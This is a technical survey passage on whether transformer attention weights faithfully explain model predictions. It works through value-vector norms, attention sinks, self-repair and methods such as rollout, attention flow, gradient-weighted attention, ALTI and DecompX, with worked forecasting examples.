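Surveys mostly leave the question open. Bibal and colleagues found a large literature whose branches rarely cite one another and whose studies often cover only one or two tasks. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. In a 2019 study described in that survey, Vashishth and colleagues reported that attention over a single text works like a simple gate and its weights explain little, but that changing the weights in translation or sentence comparison seriously harms performance. A forecast from one window of data probably resembles the single-text case, which is less favourable to treating attention as explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) suggests the dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical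 support for either side.

Papers that apply attention are often more confident in it as an explanation than the surveys are. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, acknowledges the controversy but reports a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation. The surveys report no such consensus. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses the same phrase to justify highlighting sentences in court cases, but its evidence comes from a test that removes the sentences with the largest weights and checks whether the prediction changes. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) treats the raw weights as contested and instead builds them into established attribution methods.

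Later accounts of the dispute can also be inaccurate. Kadem and Zheng present it as largely settled, with attention being a partial but valuable signal once interventions have tested it. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with arguing that causal intervention is necessary, but the 2019 reply does not argue this. Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly object to an intervention they consider badly designed. Kadem and Zheng's conclusion is still sensible, and it fits the work of Serrano and Smith, who tested attention in 2019 by setting weights to zero.

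All the numbers in the two original papers come from single attention layers in small networks. Transformers have many heads and layers, and Bibal and colleagues could name only a few studies of attention as explanation with several heads. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, study the question in language models that predict the next word. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer, which raised the average weight on these items by 16 to 24% in the models they checked. If attention to these items helped a model keep track of its context, its predictions should have improved. The predictions did not change in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, showed signs of getting worse in the larger one, and were about as good as before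 in OPT-1.3B.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention reflects what a model does but does not control it. But their largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and they ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds each. They confirmed the shift in attention weight only between words five positions apart, whereas the improvements they did not find were at distances of 40 to 90. Pushing every head uniformly also provides little evidence about whether one head's weights explain one prediction, which is what readers of heat maps usually want to know.

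## Why a large weight can have little effect on the output

In experiments from 2019, shuffling the attention weights often barely changed a model's prediction, even when one word had a large share of the weight. At least seven features of these models can cause this. Some make the weight a poor measure of what an item contributes, and others prevent the usual tests from detecting a real contribution. They are easier to understand starting from the simplest case, in which an item's weight is close to its contribution.

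### When a weight is close to a contribution

Take a model with one attention head in one layer. Each value vector $v_j$ depends on item $j$ alone, and the output layer multiplies the context vector by fixed coefficients $w$. If $s_j = w \cdot v_j$ is the number that the output layer computes from item $j$'s value vector, the forecast, apart from a constant, is

$$z = w \cdot c = \sum_j a_j s_j$$

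Item $j$ contributes $a_j s_j$ to the forecast. When the $s_j$ have the same sign and similar sizes, the contributions are roughly proportional to the weights. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with $s_j$ of 12, 10 and 8 give contributions of 7.2, 3.0 and 0.8, which add up to a forecast of 11.0.

Even then, "contribution" means a comparison with an item that adds zero. Deleting an item gives a different answer, because the softmax spreads its weight over the others. The forecast then falls by

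$$\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(s_j - z)$$

Deleting the first item lowers the forecast by 1.5. Deleting the second, which contributed 3.0, raises it by 0.43, because its value of 10 is below the weighted average of 11. If all three $s_j$ were 10, each weight would equal its item's share of the forecast, but deleting any one item would not change the forecast.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* works out what two standard attribution methods return for a text classifier of this kind. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the input vector $x_t$ of word $t$ is

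$$\nabla_{x_t} z = a_t \left[ W_v^{\top} w + \frac{s_t - z}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_k^{\top} q \right]$$

The matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the value and key vectors, and $q$ is the query. The first term in the bracket is the word's effect through its value vector, and the second is its effect through its own attention weight. Gradients and attention weights correlate in such a simple model because the bracket is multiplied by $a_t$. But the bracket can have any size and sign, and a heat map of the weights doesn't show it.

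The other method, LIME, replaces random words with a placeholder in many copies of the text, then fits a linear model to the predictions for those copies. For long texts of distinct words, a word's LIME score is about $1.5\,(a_t s_t - a'_t s'_t)$, where the primed values are those of the placeholder in the same position. If $s_t = 0$, the first term is zero, however large the word's weight. According to the paper, these formulas may not carry over to deeper models.

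### Hidden states that already mix the inputs

Outside this simple case, value vectors usually come from hidden states that also carry information from other steps and variables. The gradient of a hidden state with respect to each input roughly indicates how much the state depends on that input.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, computed these gradients for BERT on 408 examples that averaged 58 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each hidden state, they divided the length of each input token's gradient by the sum of the lengths for all input tokens. The token at the hidden state's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last.

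A hidden state is still linked to the token at its position. A share of 10.7% is about six times an even share among 58 tokens, and in the last two layers the token at the same position was still the largest single contributor in about 70% of cases. Brunner and colleagues could also recover the right token from 93% of the final hidden states with a linear transformation and a nearest-neighbour search. So a bright cell in a late layer usually has the right token label, but that token contributed only a small part of the hidden state.

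*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) reports a likely symptom of mixing in LSTM classifiers. In Amazon reviews, punctuation marks made up 10.5% of the tokens but received 34.0% of the attention weight. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the hidden states at these positions summarise the surrounding text. If so, an attention map that highlights commas looks absurd but correctly shows where the model got its information.

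In a forecasting model, the same calculation gives every time step and variable a share of each hidden state. The inputs need a common scale first, because otherwise a pressure in pascals would seem to matter far less than the same pressure in bars. The shares are only a rough guide to what a hidden state contains, because gradients measure sensitivity to small changes.

### The size and direction of value vectors

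An attention weight multiplies a vector, so an item with a large weight can have little effect on the output if its vector is small. For example, an item with weight 0.9 that adds 0.1 per unit of weight contributes 0.09, while an item with weight 0.1 that adds 5 per unit contributes 0.50, more than five times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, correct for this by measuring the weighted vector instead of the weight. They write a head's output at position $i$ as

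$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

so that $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix $W^O$. Their score for item $j$ is the length $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. Computing it takes one pass through the model.

In BERT, the lengths of the vectors $f(x)$ typically varied by 22% around a head's average, but in the most variable head the longest was 13 times the shortest. Accounting for these lengths mattered most for the separator token, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage and on which earlier work had found very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token's vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed little to the output. Ordinary words showed almost no such pattern (−0.06). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their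 weights hardly differed. In these models, the weights alone therefore overstate how much some heavily weighted tokens contribute.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used both scores to match German words with their English translations inside a transformer. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. This is encouraging, but the reference alignments show how the two sentences correspond, not what the model used. Large lengths did not guarantee accurate matches either. When they matched each source word with the English word the model was about to produce, the layer with the greatest average length had an error rate of 83.0%.

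A long weighted vector can still have little effect on the output, because length doesn't account for direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and the output layer may be insensitive to a long vector's direction. With a linear output, $a_j s_j$ accounts for both effects. In a deeper network, one can approximate it by multiplying the weighted vector by the gradient of the model's output with respect to the head's output.

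### Many sets of weights with the same output

For the 179 tokens of an average IMDb review, alternative weights that preserve the score of a simple classifier like the one above have to satisfy two equations:

$$\sum_j a_j s_j = z, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1$$

With two equations in 179 unknowns, the weights can move in 177 independent directions without changing the score (178 if all the $s_j$ are equal). The weights must also stay non-negative, which limits how far they can move but not the number of directions. The adversarial searches of 2019 found their alternative weights in this space.

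If three items have $s_j$ values of 2, 1 and 0, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 1. Weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 give the same score, although the middle item changes from the brightest cell in the heatmap to the darkest.

Brunner and colleagues look for weights that preserve a head's entire output vector, and therefore everything the network computes from it, which is a stricter condition than an unchanged score. The transformed value vectors $f(x_j)$ form the rows of a matrix $T$. A change $\tilde{a}$ in the weights has no effect on the output if $\tilde{a}T = 0$, and the set of all such changes is the left null space of $T$. With $n$ items and value vectors of dimension $d_v$, at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ are independent, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions of change preserve both the output and the weights' sum of one. Softmax weights are always above zero, so there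 is room for at least a small change along these directions, though very little when one item has nearly all the weight.

BERT's heads have $d_v = 64$, so an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions. A forecasting model with a week of hourly data and heads of dimension 16 would have at least 151. For a 30-step window and heads of dimension 64, the formula does not guarantee any free directions, and the weights may be unique unless some value vectors are combinations of others. The singular values of $T$ show how many directions are actually free or nearly free.

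*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head's own queries and keys could produce them. This condition can rule out many of the alternatives that Brunner and colleagues counted. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already made a similar objection to overwritten weights.

To deal with the free directions, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that lies in the null space:

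$$a^{\perp} = a - \text{Proj}_{\text{LN}(T)}\,a$$

The remainder, called effective attention, gives the same head output. In BERT, it was identical to ordinary attention for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as inputs grew longer. Effective attention lacked the peak on the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there.

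Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a projection that keeps the total at one. Brunner and colleagues had earlier considered this constraint but doubted that anyone could interpret the result, because it would still include some of the weight that has no influence on the output.

The choice of projection changes the result in the three-item example. From weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, effective attention gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, while the projection that preserves the total gives one third to each item. The actual contributions $a_j s_j$ are 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so neither projection identifies the middle item as the largest contributor. Both measure how much of the pattern of weights the output determines, rather than each item's contribution, and are better suited to checking a heat map than to replacing one.

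### Weights without a sign

Attention weights are never negative, so a large weight may mark evidence against the prediction. In a review that praises the service and calls the food "horrible garbage", the praise and the criticism can both get large weights. In a demand forecast, an hour with a large weight may lower the predicted demand.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this directly. For each input, they take the item $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in the class $\hat{y}$ that it originally predicted:

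$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

The explanation violates faithfulness if its score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so they violate it whenever removing the top item makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing an item: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token or a zero vector.

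The table gives the share of violations for reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0). "Gradient" here means the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × absolute value of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

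If the effects were random, removing the top item would raise the model's confidence half the time, so a violation rate of 40% is poor. Liu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the missing sign, but their figures suggest that the largest attention weight also often fails the test because it is on the wrong item, which adding a sign would not fix. On AG News, multiplying by the absolute value of the gradient reduces violations from 28% to 7%. Every score is still positive, so the improvement must come from choosing a different top item. Restoring the sign then reduces violations only from 7% to 3%.

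The test covers only the top item and the direction of its effect. The length-based score of Kobayashi and colleagues had about as many violations as raw weights, which makes sense because lengths, like weights, have no sign. Violations became more frequent as Liu and colleagues added layers between the attention layer and the output. One can run the same check on a forecast by removing the top-weighted step and recording whether the forecast rises or falls, provided the model can sensibly run without that step.

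### A total that has to go somewhere

Many transformers put most of their attention weight on one fixed item, usually the first token, whatever the input contains. Researchers call this an attention sink. A widely discussed explanation, given in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), is that softmax weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no key is relevant to the query.

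Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, describes two heads from earlier studies that fit this account. In both cases, the sink seems to switch the head off. Barbero and colleagues reported in 2025 that one head in the language model Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. They argue that sinks let a model control how much information mixes between positions. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that was active on computer code but put its weight on the first position on ordinary prose.

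Ran-Milo proves that some tasks require such a switch. The proof uses a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding items at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the model put a fair amount of weight on ordinary items at an ordinary position, the value transformation would have to shrink those items' vectors almost to zero to keep the output there at zero. But the model uses the same transformation at the trigger, so it could not recover their average there. The weight at ordinary positions must therefore go to the start token, whose value vector can be zero without causing this problem.

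For a single softmax layer, this holds at every ordinary position, and nearly all the weight goes to the start token once the error is small enough. For several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Attention that sets negative scores to zero instead of using softmax, and does not force the weights to sum to one, solves the task with no weight on the start token. Models trained on the task behaved as the theorems predict.

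The proof shows that sinks are necessary for one artificial task, but it doesn't show that every sink in a real model switches its head off. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) offers a rival explanation, in which training with a softmax pushes the weights towards a few items, which alone can produce sinks. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model. A large weight on the first item is therefore not enough to conclude that a head is idle, so one should again check the length of the weighted vector.

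Averaging the weight on each position over many different inputs can reveal a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses the average share on the first position, which it calls sink mass. With 160 tokens, an even share would be about 0.006, so a sink mass of 0.5 is eighty times the even share. In a forecasting transformer, the oldest step in the window would be a natural place to look for a sink. If that step holds 0.8 of the weight in every window and its value vector is nearly zero, a reader who treats attention weight as influence will wrongly report that the model has a long memory.

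### Hidden states that resemble one another

If all the hidden states were identical, any attention weights would give the same context vector. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that hidden states in LSTMs are similar enough for the weights to lose much of their meaning. They measure this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states for that input, which is 1 when all the hidden states point the same way.

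Mohankumar and colleagues found average conicity between 0.43 and 0.77 across their datasets, compared with 0.08 on IMDb and 0.02 on Diabetes for random vectors in the same space. Adding conicity to the training loss reduced it on IMDb from 0.69 to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. They report that shuffling the attention weights changed the new model's predictions, as it should if the weights affect the output.

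However, "near-identical" overstates the similarity of the ordinary LSTM's hidden states. A cosine of 0.43 to 0.77 corresponds to an angle of roughly 40 to 65 degrees from the mean. Conicity also does not measure how the output layer responds to differences between hidden states. On Diabetes, conicity was 0.61, higher than on Yelp or Amazon, yet Tutek and Šnajder's Diabetes model could not tolerate any change to its attention weights. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained separate models, but it suggests that small differences between hidden states can be decisive if the output layer responds to them.

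Testing each hidden state on its own, as Tutek and Šnajder do, is a better check. In the simple model, this means comparing the $s_j$. If they hardly differ, the weights are interchangeable for that prediction, whatever the angles. Slowly changing series are prone to this problem because neighbouring steps often produce similar hidden states. It may then make sense to read the weights of a block of steps together and ignore which step in the block has the largest weight.

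### Compensation when one weight changes

The last mechanism has more to do with the tests than with the weights. An item that matters and has a large weight can still appear unimportant when it is the only one removed.

Removing an item with a large weight may not change the output, because its weight can move to another item with the same value. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. In their example, three items have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the score of either of the first two items moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third item, and the output drops to 0. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two soldiers. Stopping either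 one does not save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither is responsible.

Gradients have the same blind spot. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weight $a_j$, its gradient with respect to the score $e_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When the items with substantial weights all have similar $g_j$, the differences are close to zero, and so is the gradient. In the example, $g_1 = g_2 = 1$, but the gradients with respect to the first two scores are both zero.

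To see whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues searched language models of 1 to 9 billion parameters for influential weights whose neighbours in the sum had similar gradients. They found such weights in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds that they chose for convenience. More convincingly, removing the two largest scores together consistently changed the output by more than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

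The proposed remedy, GIM, flattens the softmax when it computes gradients, which approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. It also corrects for two other interactions, and it beat most rival gradient methods on language tasks. But the softmax correction contributed little to that success. On yes-or-no questions with a LLaMA model of 1 billion parameters, removing it lowered comprehensiveness (the fall in the predicted probability when the top-ranked inputs are removed) only from 0.69 to 0.68. Removing the correction for layer normalisation lowered it to 0.36.

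Layer normalisation, which rescales a position's hidden state to a standard size, can also compensate for a missing component. Suppose two components add perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, and layer normalisation rescales their total from length 5 to length 1. The second component then has length 0.8. Without the first component, the second would be rescaled to length 1 instead, which makes up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies this effect by removing whole attention heads, and finds that a sparse set of neurons in later layers also compensates. The paper measures only the heads' direct effects on the output, not effects that pass through other components.

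If deleting one item doesn't change the output, that is only weak evidence that its weight is meaningless, because other items may make up for its absence. Deleting the top-weighted items one at a time and then together tests for this. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the items can substitute for one another.

There is less evidence for time series. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested attribution methods on three models and three hospital prediction tasks. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input back through the layers, did worse than random highlighting in three of the nine combinations, all with attention models. Fan and colleagues suspect that self-repair is the cause. However, GIM did worse than random in two combinations and ranked first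 only on a model without attention, though it should have helped if self-repair were the main problem. They suggest that GIM's benefits may appear only in much larger transformers. They did not compare single with joint deletions, which would have tested for self-repair more directly.

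## Combining weights across heads and layers

To get a single heat map from a transformer, one has to combine the attention weights across the heads within each layer and then across the layers. The method chosen for either step can change which input ranks highest.

### Averaging, selecting and weighting heads

The most common choice is to average the weights of all heads in a layer. This is exact if all the heads apply their weights to the same value vectors, which is why the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting model, shares value vectors across heads. In an ordinary transformer, each head has its own value vectors and output matrix, so the same weight can have very different effects in different heads.

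Suppose seven of eight heads are idle for a given forecast and put 0.9 of their weight on the oldest step, while the eighth puts 0.8 on lag 3. Averaging the eight heads gives the oldest step at least 0.79 and lag 3 only 0.10, even though the only active head attends mostly to lag 3.

Heads differ a lot in how much they affect a model's performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the output of one head at a time to zero in a trained English–French translation model. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder changed the translation score significantly, and removing four of those eight improved it. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) similarly reported that no single head made a significant difference to the summarization score, even among heads whose attention followed an interpretable pattern.

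Other heads can make up for a missing one, so these results do not mean that most heads are useless. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads together, and about 40% of BERT's, before performance dropped sharply. Most layers could run on their single best head, but keeping only one head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered a score of 36 by more than 13 points.

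One could therefore select heads instead of averaging them. Picking the head with the most sensible-looking map selects for plausibility, so the selection should rest on the head's effect. Michel and colleagues estimate this effect without removing anything:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\text{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The absolute value keeps helpful and harmful effects on different inputs from cancelling. Because $I_h$ is an average over a dataset, it can be low for a head that rarely matters but strongly affected the forecast being explained. Gradient-weighted attention avoids this problem by using gradients computed for that forecast alone.

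### Two layers, three answers

Now take a model with one head per layer, two layers, and a window of two steps. A mask stops the older step from attending to the newer one, and the model reads its forecast from the newer step's final hidden state. The attention matrices are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the older step in the top row and left column. How much of the forecast comes from the older step?

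Using only the last layer's weights gives an answer of 0.5. This calculation assumes that each hidden state entering that layer represents only its own time step, but in this model the newer step's hidden state already contains information from the older one.

Multiplying the matrices accounts for that. The newer step's row of $A_2A_1$ is $0.5\,(1, 0) + 0.5\,(0.8, 0.2) = (0.9, 0.1)$, so the older step's share is 0.9. A transformer layer also adds each position's previous hidden state to the weighted sum through the residual connection, which the plain product leaves out.

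If the residual connection gets half of the total in each layer, the newer step's rows become (0.4, 0.6) and (0.25, 0.75). The product is $0.25\,(1, 0) + 0.75\,(0.4, 0.6) = (0.55, 0.45)$, so the older step's share drops to 0.55.

That last answer is exact for a very simple model in which every hidden state is a single number, the value vectors equal the hidden states, and there are no feed-forward or normalisation layers. If the readings are $x_1$ (older) and $x_2$ (newer), the forecast is $2.2\,x_1 + 1.8\,x_2$, so the coefficients' shares of their total are 0.55 and 0.45. Even in this model, the shares don't measure how much each reading contributes to a particular forecast. With readings of 3 and −1, the older step contributes 6.6 and the newer one −1.8, giving a forecast of 4.8.

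### Attention rollout

The calculation that gave 0.55 is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. For $L$ layers, with $\bar{A}_l$ the head-averaged weights of layer $l$,

$$R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}_l + I\right)$$

Each entry of $R$ is a sum over all routes from an input to a position in the final layer, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it. For a classifier such as BERT, the relevant row is the one for the special token that the model uses to make its prediction.

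Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and compared the changes in the prediction with the attention scores. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout, but a simpler measure, the first layer's raw weights, had a correlation of 0.69. On a DistilBERT sentiment model, where they compared the scores with gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights.

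Rollout gives the residual connection half the weight by convention, without measuring its true share. If that share were 0.8 in the two-step model, the older step's share would be 0.24 and the ranking would reverse. Kobayashi and colleagues' follow-up to their length-based score suggests that the residual connection dominates in BERT, so rollout probably exaggerates how much the positions mix.

Masks that hide later time steps cause a different problem, a bias toward older steps, which matters for forecasting. Suppose each of three time steps attends evenly to itself and everything before it. After two layers, the plain product gives the oldest step 61% of the newest step's total and the newest step itself only 11%, because attention can only move backwards in time. Neither layer gives the oldest step extra weight. Rollout, which allows for residual connections, reduces the bias but still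 gives the oldest step 32% and the middle one 24%. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and advise correcting for how many positions each step can attend to.

The bright cells can also appear elsewhere. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model that handles images and text, and found large artefacts on the last two image patches. It gives the mask as the suspected cause there too.

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores value vectors and feed-forward layers, gives the same map for every class, and cannot distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to a regression transformer over input features and appropriately treats the result as a description of how attention passes information, not of how the hidden states evolve.

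### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each attention weight, after adjusting for residual connections, as the capacity of a pipe. An input's score is the maximum flow the pipes can carry between that input and the final position. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that share a pipe must split its capacity.

In the two-step model, one route to the older step has pipes with capacities of 0.25 and 1, so it carries 0.25. Another has capacities of 0.75 and 0.4, so it carries 0.4. The older step's score is therefore 0.65. The same calculation gives the newer step 0.60. The two scores add up to 1.25, so they are not shares of a whole.

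On the verb task, flow did about as well as rollout against word replacement (0.70) and somewhat better against gradients (0.61 compared with 0.54), but it requires much more computation. According to Abnar and Zuidema, computation grows as $d\,n^2$ for rollout and $d^2 n^4$ for flow, with $d$ layers and $n$ positions. Going from a 30-step window to a week of hourly data multiplies the rollout term by 31 and the flow term by nearly 1,000. *AtMan* dismissed flow as too computationally demanding for large language models. Flow also misses everything rollout misses, since it starts from the same weights.

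### Gradient-weighted attention, step by step

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, wanted maps that depend on the predicted class. Their method combined gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score of a class backwards through the network under rules that keep its total constant. This requires special code for every type of layer. A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped the relevance propagation and got almost the same results. For a model with only self-attention, the simplified method works like this:

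1. Run the model, choose an output $y$ (for a classifier, the score of one class), and compute the gradient of $y$ with respect to every attention weight.
2. Start with $R = I$, so that each position represents only itself.
3. In each layer, from the input upwards, multiply every weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. Call the result $\bar{A}$.
4. Replace $R$ with $R + \bar{A}R$.
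5. After the last layer, read the row of the position from which the model takes its output.

An attention weight multiplied by its gradient estimates how much the output would fall if that weight were zero and the others were unchanged. The product reflects the value vector and, through the gradient, everything later layers do with it. A head with almost no effect on the chosen output has products near zero, so it adds little to the average.

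In the two-step model with readings of 3 and −1, the clipped products for the newer step are (3.6, 0) in the first layer and (3.0, 0.6) in the second. The older step has 1.5 for itself in the first layer and 0 in the second, because the forecast doesn't depend on its final hidden state. After step 4 has run for both layers, the newer step's row is (13.26, 1.60), which correctly ranks the older step first. However, the newer reading gets a positive score even though it lowered the forecast. The scores also don't add up to the forecast, partly because a first-layer gradient already includes the effect of the second layer, and multiplying by the second layer's map counts that effect again.

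A more serious problem for forecasts is that the ranking can depend on the output's unit, because gradients carry that unit and the identity matrix has none. If the forecast of 4.8 is in megawatts and the model expresses it in tens of megawatts, every gradient shrinks tenfold and the row becomes (0.73, 1.06). The newer step now ranks first, although only the unit has changed. Chefer and colleagues noticed that gradient weighting tends to make the maps small compared with the identity. They rescale the maps when combining text with images, but not in the rule for plain self-attention. Anyone who uses the method on a forecasting model should fix the output's scale beforehand and check that the ranking stays the same under other scales.

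Their main evidence comes from an image classifier. They masked pixels in order of score and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The last layer's raw weights scored 24.0, rollout 20.1, the 2020 method 17.0 and the simplified one 17.3. The 2020 paper also reports a score of 18.0 for applying the gradient and relevance weighting to the last layer alone. Most of the improvement over raw attention came from reweighting within one layer, and only about one point came from combining the layers.

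### Tracking vectors instead of weights

Another approach keeps rollout's layer-by-layer structure but replaces the attention weights with measures of what each position adds. Kobayashi and colleagues first used the length of the weighted value vector, and in 2021 they extended the measure to include the residual connection around the attention step and the first of a layer's two normalisation steps.

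Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, also included the layer's second residual connection and second normalisation step, then multiplied the resulting matrices as in rollout. They judged the methods by rank correlation with gradient scores. On film-review sentences, ordinary rollout had a correlation of −0.24, slightly worse than a random ranking. Replacing the fixed half with a measured residual share raised it to 0.19, and GlobEnc reached 0.77. Users should be cautious about partial versions, because including more of the computation doesn't reliably improve a map until nearly all of it is included. Lengths with the residual connection reached 0.73, but adding the first normalisation step brought the correlation down to −0.21, and adding the second restored it.

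Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to using lengths, which ignore direction. In their method, ALTI, the score depends on how close each vector $T_i(x_j)$ comes to the total $y_i$ that the vectors add up to:

$$c_{ij} \propto \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)$$

The subscript 1 means distances are sums of absolute differences. Suppose two vectors are (5, 0) and (−2, 0), so their total is (3, 0). Dividing credit by vector length would give a ratio of 5 to 2, while ALTI assigns all the credit to the first vector and none to the second, which points in the opposite direction from the total.

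On the same kind of sentences, comprehensiveness, which is measured by removing the top-ranked words, was 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc, 0.199 to 0.223 for five gradient methods and 0.317 for ALTI. GlobEnc agreed closely with the gradient methods but was less faithful than they were by this measure. When Ferrando and colleagues kept the multiplication across layers and changed only the score, comprehensiveness reached 0.300 with distances and 0.134 with lengths. Much of rollout's poor record may therefore be due to its input weights.

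Both methods still reduce each vector to one number before moving to the next layer, and both leave out the feed-forward layers and the final classifier. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, instead carry the vectors themselves through the whole model. Every hidden state becomes a sum with one part per input:

$$x_i^{\,l} = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\,l}$$

Attention and residual connections act on each part separately. In the two-step model, the newer step's value after the first layer consists of 2.4 from the older reading and −1.2 from its own. After the second layer, these parts are 6.6 and −1.8, which are the true contributions of the two readings, including their signs.

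A feed-forward layer is harder to split because its activation function is not linear. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through the origin that gives the correct output for the current input. If the function returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, parts of 5 and −3 add up to 2, the line has a slope of 1, and both parts pass through unchanged. With parts of 3 and −5, the output and the slope are both zero, so neither input gets credit, even though removing the −5 would have raised the output to 3. DecompX's parts therefore add up exactly to the output, but they don't always show how an intervention would change it. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX beat gradient methods and earlier vector methods in tests that removed inputs.

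| Method | Depends on chosen output | Sign | Value vectors | Feed-forward layers | Cost beyond the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights | no | no | no | no | almost none |
| Rollout | no | no | no | no | one matrix product per layer |
| Attention flow | no | no | no | no | a maximum-flow problem per input |
| Gradient-weighted attention | yes | negative products dropped | through gradients | through gradients | one backward pass per output |
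| GlobEnc | no | no | yes, by length | no | small; seconds for 256 sentences |
| ALTI | no | no, opposing vectors get zero | yes, by distance | no | vector distances in each layer |
| DecompX | yes | yes | yes | yes, approximately | $n$ vectors carried at each of $n$ positions |

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

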